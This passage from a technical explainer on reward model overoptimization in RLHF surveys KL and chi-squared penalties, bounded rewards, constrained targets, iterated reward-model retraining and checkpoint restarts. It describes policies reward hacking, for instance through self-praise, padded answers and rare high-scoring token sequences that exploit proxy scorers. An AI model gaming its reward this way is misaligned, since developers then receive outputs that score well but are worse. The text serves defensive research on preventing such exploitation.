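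All the training curves were artificial, and Zhang and colleagues say the main missing check is a test on real training records. Real healthy runs often flatten instead of rising to the end, which makes two consecutive falls much more common. If quality is constant and the errors are independent, three scores in a row have a one-in-six chance of being in descending order. Over ten checks, the chance of this happening at least once is 77%. Stopping a flat run does little harm, but a run that is still improving slowly looks almost the same and could be stopped by mistake.

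### Where a KL penalty fails

A checkpoint from before the peak may already exploit the reward model, and it can't be better than the best policy the run produced. A developer who wants a better policy from the same reward model can train again with tighter constraints. The usual constraint is a KL penalty, although in the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues it worked no better than early stopping.

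A KL penalty can also fail completely if the scorer sometimes makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for heavy-tailed errors, which become rarer with size more slowly than any exponential curve. The argument runs as follows:

1. The proxy reward is true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality isn't, very high scores come almost entirely from errors.
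2. Take a very high score t, and let q be the starting policy's chance of writing an answer that scores above it.
3. Change the policy so that it writes such answers with probability 1/t and otherwise behaves as before. The average proxy reward rises by about 1 point or more, because 1/t × t = 1.
4. The KL distance of this change is roughly (1/t) × log((1/t)/q).
5. If q shrinks exponentially, log(1/q) grows in proportion to t, so the distance doesn't vanish. If the tail is heavy, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, and the distance shrinks towards zero.
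6. The same reasoning works for a gain of 10 points or 1,000. The policy can therefore earn any proxy reward at almost no KL distance, while nearly all its answers stay the same and average quality hardly changes.

The table gives the exact KL distance for step 3 with one tail of each kind:

| High score t | Light tail, q = e^(−t) | Heavy tail, q = 1/t³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 nats | 0.37 nats |
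| 100 | 0.94 nats | 0.08 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.99 nats | 0.013 nats |

No fixed penalty per nat rules out this kind of exploitation. Even at 10 points of reward per nat, the penalty for the last change in the heavy-tailed column is only 0.13 points, while the change increases the reward by at least 1 point.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them, since answers this rare may never appear. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous.

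They then searched for token sequences that the larger model would score very highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and was extremely improbable under the starting policy. Using it for 1% of answers would take about 13 nats of KL divergence from that policy and raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points.

Light-tailed reward model errors don't make a KL penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that with such errors, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit, but the proof assumes that the errors are independent of quality. They note that real errors seem to violate this assumption. Overoptimization in ordinary RLHF runs therefore doesn't require heavy-tailed errors.

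### Measuring distance differently

The heavy-tail argument works because KL distance charges little for making a very rare answer somewhat less rare. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend chi-squared divergence instead:

χ² = E[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] − 1

The average runs over the current policy's answers. KL distance averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so an answer that becomes 10,000 times more likely counts as 9.2 instead of 10,000. The two measures can rank the same changes in opposite orders:

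| Change in the policy | KL distance (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| A good answer rises from 49% to 78% | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| An exploit rises from one in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 100 |

The second change is the heavy-tailed case with t = 100 from the previous table. Its KL penalty is smaller than that of the useful change, but its chi-squared penalty is about 300 times larger.

Chi-squared divergence also gives a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and gold reward on the starting policy's answers, and measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward for the starting policy. Then

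gold gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Suppose r is 0.8. If the proxy reward has risen by 1 standard deviation and χ² is 1, the gold reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the proxy reward has risen by 1.5 but χ² is 9, the bound is −0.375, so the gold reward may have declined. A developer can estimate r before training by having a gold judge grade a sample of the starting policy's answers.

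The practical advantage in RLHF looks small so far. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies against a small reward model and used a larger one as the gold reward. They tried several strengths of each penalty and reported the best, as a median over five runs:

| Training | Gold reward | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
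| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

The KL and chi-squared penalties each prevented the collapse. The difference between them was smaller than the variation among the KL runs, but the chi-squared results were more consistent and depended less on the strength of the penalty.

A second change, which matters more for agents that act over many steps, is to base the penalty on the states the policy reaches together with its actions in them. The usual penalty compares only the probabilities of individual actions, but small changes in action can add up to a very different outcome. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time let patients' glucose levels move far outside the healthy range. Training with the usual penalty failed to improve on the starting policy there, while penalizing states and actions together produced large improvements. For a chatbot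 that writes one answer to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

### Limiting how much a high score can earn

Another solution to the heavy-tail problem, which Kwa and colleagues also mention, is to put an upper bound on the reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, do this by comparing each answer with a reference answer from the starting policy:

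reward = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, reference answer))

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward is the probability that the reward model assigns to the new answer being better than the reference. A new answer that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5, and one that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88. Going from 4 to 6 points higher adds less than 0.02, so an exploit that raises the score by 50 points gets little more reward than a clearly better answer.

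In the main test, Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO for one pass through the data. An AI judge, DeepSeek-V3, compared the final policies with the starting policy on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The win rates below include a correction for length:

| Training reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.1% |
| ODIN's quality output | 0.0% |
| Reward clipped to one standard deviation from its running mean | 0.0% |
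| WARM's average of five reward models | 60.7% |
| Reward rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the lead over the reference | 70.8% |

A win rate of 0.1% means the ordinary policy had collapsed almost completely. The KL penalty in this test was weak, and in a separate comparison a stronger one also reduced the damage. The table is therefore better evidence about preventing a collapse than about subtle exploitation. ODIN's correction for length didn't prevent this collapse, but it may still be useful in other cases.

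The bound did little to raise the quality of the best checkpoint. It mainly kept quality high for longer, so the choice of stopping point matters less. Ordinary PPO also collapsed with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the bounded reward prevented both collapses. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, neither reward led to a collapse, and the bound made less difference.

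The benefit was smaller with GRPO. Fu and colleagues think this is because huge rewards mainly disrupt PPO's critic, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO's rescaling probably also undoes part of the bound's effect, since it scales up even tiny differences within a group. If three answers lead the reference by 4 points and a fourth leads by 6, their advantages are the same with or without the bound.

Fu and colleagues suggest stopping when the bounded reward levels off, because the win rate in their runs was still high at that point. But the sigmoid that bounds the reward levels off whenever the reward model strongly prefers the policy's answers, whether or not that preference is correct. The gold reward still needs to be measured, and the plateau is a good time to do it.

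### Setting a target for each part of the reward

Many rewards combine several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each score can stop tracking quality at a different level, so a single stopping point may be too late for one and too early for another. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) give each score its own target, set at the level where quality peaks.

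Researchers trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two scores as rewards. One measured overlap with the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The gold reward was an average of other text-quality and diversity measures. When they trained on either score alone, the gold reward rose and then fell. Because the two scores were correlated, the levels at which the gold reward peaked were different when the scores were considered together than when each was considered alone.

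The most successful version keeps the policy as close as possible to its starting point while hitting both targets. The algorithm raises a score's weight when the score is below its target and lowers it when the score is above. The weight can become negative, so that further increases in the score are penalized. This version ended with a higher gold reward than ordinary PPO and was more stable when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

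Finding the targets took 10 training runs, but Moskovitz and colleagues also found a way to do it in a single longer run. Both methods need gold measurements. The experiment used a small model and automatic measures instead of human ratings, so it shows that the method can work but not how well it would work with modern reward models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the approach to a single learned reward model, with one target for its score.

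### Retraining on the policy's current answers

Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons can correct its errors, whereas limits on the policy only reduce their influence. The new comparisons need to use answers from the current policy, as the worked example with answers A, B and C in the first section shows. The scorer overrated C, which the starting policy wrote only 2% of the time. Only 8% of random pairs of different answers from that policy include C, compared with 92% after training at λ = 0.05. The same number of comparisons then gives about 12 times as much information about the error that the policy is exploiting.

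Meta used this approach for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), labellers supplied comparisons in weekly batches, and Meta collected new ones on the latest model's answers before each round of tuning. The paper warns that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade without these new comparisons.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well such repetition works. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model and ran PPO for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxies had 70 or 160 million. They ran most settings eight times.

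They varied what each round took from earlier ones:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only, all rounds, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Using all rounds worked best |
| Reward | Latest reward model, the mean or minimum score of all the models, or an average of their weights | Little difference with small models. The mean and minimum improved most with larger ones |
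| Starting policy | The original policy, the latest one, or a blend | The original policy was the most reliable |

In the first round, the gold reward collapsed to below its starting level at distances beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, every method of choosing comparisons kept it positive even at large distances, if the policy restarted from the original each time. Using all the comparisons gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

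More data doesn't fully explain this improvement. A reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first reward model, which was trained on the same number. The main difference was that the new comparisons covered answers from a trained policy. This is good evidence that fresh comparisons repair drift, although this setting had only four runs.

The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues observe that there was less to correct as the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed. The amount of new data relative to old probably mattered too. When a developer keeps all the comparisons, the second round doubles the data, but the fourth increases it by only a third.

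Fresh comparisons cover the previous policy's outputs, not those of the policy that the next round will produce. In every round, the difference between the distributions of proxy and gold scores grew again once the policy had moved far enough, so a developer who retrains the reward model still has to measure the gold reward and choose when to stop.

The experiment probably overstates how much retraining helps when people supply the labels, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. If labellers prefer confident wrong answers, more comparisons will teach the reward model the same preference. The models were also very small, so the number of useful retraining rounds may differ in larger systems.

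### Updating the reward model without new labels

Labels are slow and expensive to collect, so some methods adapt the reward model with the data that already exists. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives more weight to old comparisons between answers that the current policy is likely to write. In general, such a correction multiplies the loss for each comparison by

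(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) × (π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x))

where π₀ is the policy that wrote the answers. At λ = 0.05 in the worked example, a comparison of A with C gets a weight of about 17, while a comparison of A with B gets about 0.06. The reward model then learns mostly from the pairs that now matter.

Reweighting can't add information that the old data lacks, however. Because a few comparisons dominate, 1,000 weighted comparisons provide only about as much information as 47 equally weighted ones. If the starting policy had written C once in a million answers, the data would probably contain no comparison involving C, and reweighting couldn't help. Reweighting is therefore most useful when the policy has moved a moderate distance and the old data still covers its answers.

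R2M, a method from Huang and colleagues, updates the reward model at every training step. It feeds the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are the activations from the policy's last layer as it processes an answer. A small added network combines these hidden states with the reward model's own representation, giving the hidden states more influence as the run progresses. Only this network and the layer that outputs the score are updated during the run, which adds little compute.

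The updates use no human labels. For each prompt, R2M treats the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. A second term in the loss keeps the scores within each group from converging.

| Training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model | Length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.9% |
| RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO | 28.4% |
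| RLOO, updating only the reward model's output layer | 31.0% |
| RLOO with R2M | 34.5% |
| RLOO with R2M, but random noise instead of hidden states | 25.4% |

The noise test shows that the hidden states contain useful information. R2M's answers were also shorter than those from ordinary RLOO, so length doesn't explain its lead. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6% after training with R2M.

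R2M's labels are still a concern because they come from the reward model itself. If the model already overrates a padded answer, it will label that answer as preferred and reinforce its own error. In the earlier audit example with eight answers, it would label H as the winner, although H was among the worst. Huang and colleagues argue that R2M lets the policy move further without overoptimization, but their main evidence is the quality of the final policies, which doesn't show when the gold reward peaks. Until a test does, developers should keep collecting fresh labels alongside R2M.

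### When to restart from an earlier policy

Correcting the reward model doesn't by itself correct the policy. Reinforcement learning can favour a better answer only if the policy still produces one. If an exploit appears in 99.9% of answers, few groups of sampled answers contain one without it, so even a perfect reward can seldom reinforce anything better.

The KL penalty can add to the problem if the developer continues from the latest policy and measures distance from it, because the penalty then discourages changes to learned behavior, including exploits. Reducing an exploit from 90% to 10% of answers requires a KL divergence of 1.8 nats, the same as raising it from 10% to 90%.

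Wolf and colleagues observed this kind of failure in policies that continued from the previous round. These policies overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the original policy improved in every round with the same method of sampling comparisons. The researchers attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's answers after prolonged training.

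They also tried starting each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights. These policies improved steadily on average, and more so with larger reward models, but those that had overoptimized badly couldn't recover. Restarting from the original policy was more reliable, but it discarded real improvements and limited how far the policy could progress.

A developer with saved checkpoints can often keep some of those improvements by measuring how common the exploit was at each checkpoint and restarting from the last one before it began to spread. In the CHERRL health run that rewarded self-praise, for example, exploitation began at step 460, so step 400 would be a reasonable choice. If exploitation was present from the first check, as in the science run with a weak judge, restarting from the original policy is safer. Continuing from the latest policy makes sense only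 if the exploit is still uncommon and the policy's answers remain varied.

The restarted policy can relearn an old behavior if the developer fine-tunes it on answers from the failed run, as OpenAI's creature-word case illustrates. Those answers are more useful for testing the repaired reward model before training resumes. If the reward model still scores the exploiting answers above ordinary good ones, the policy is likely to relearn the same exploit.
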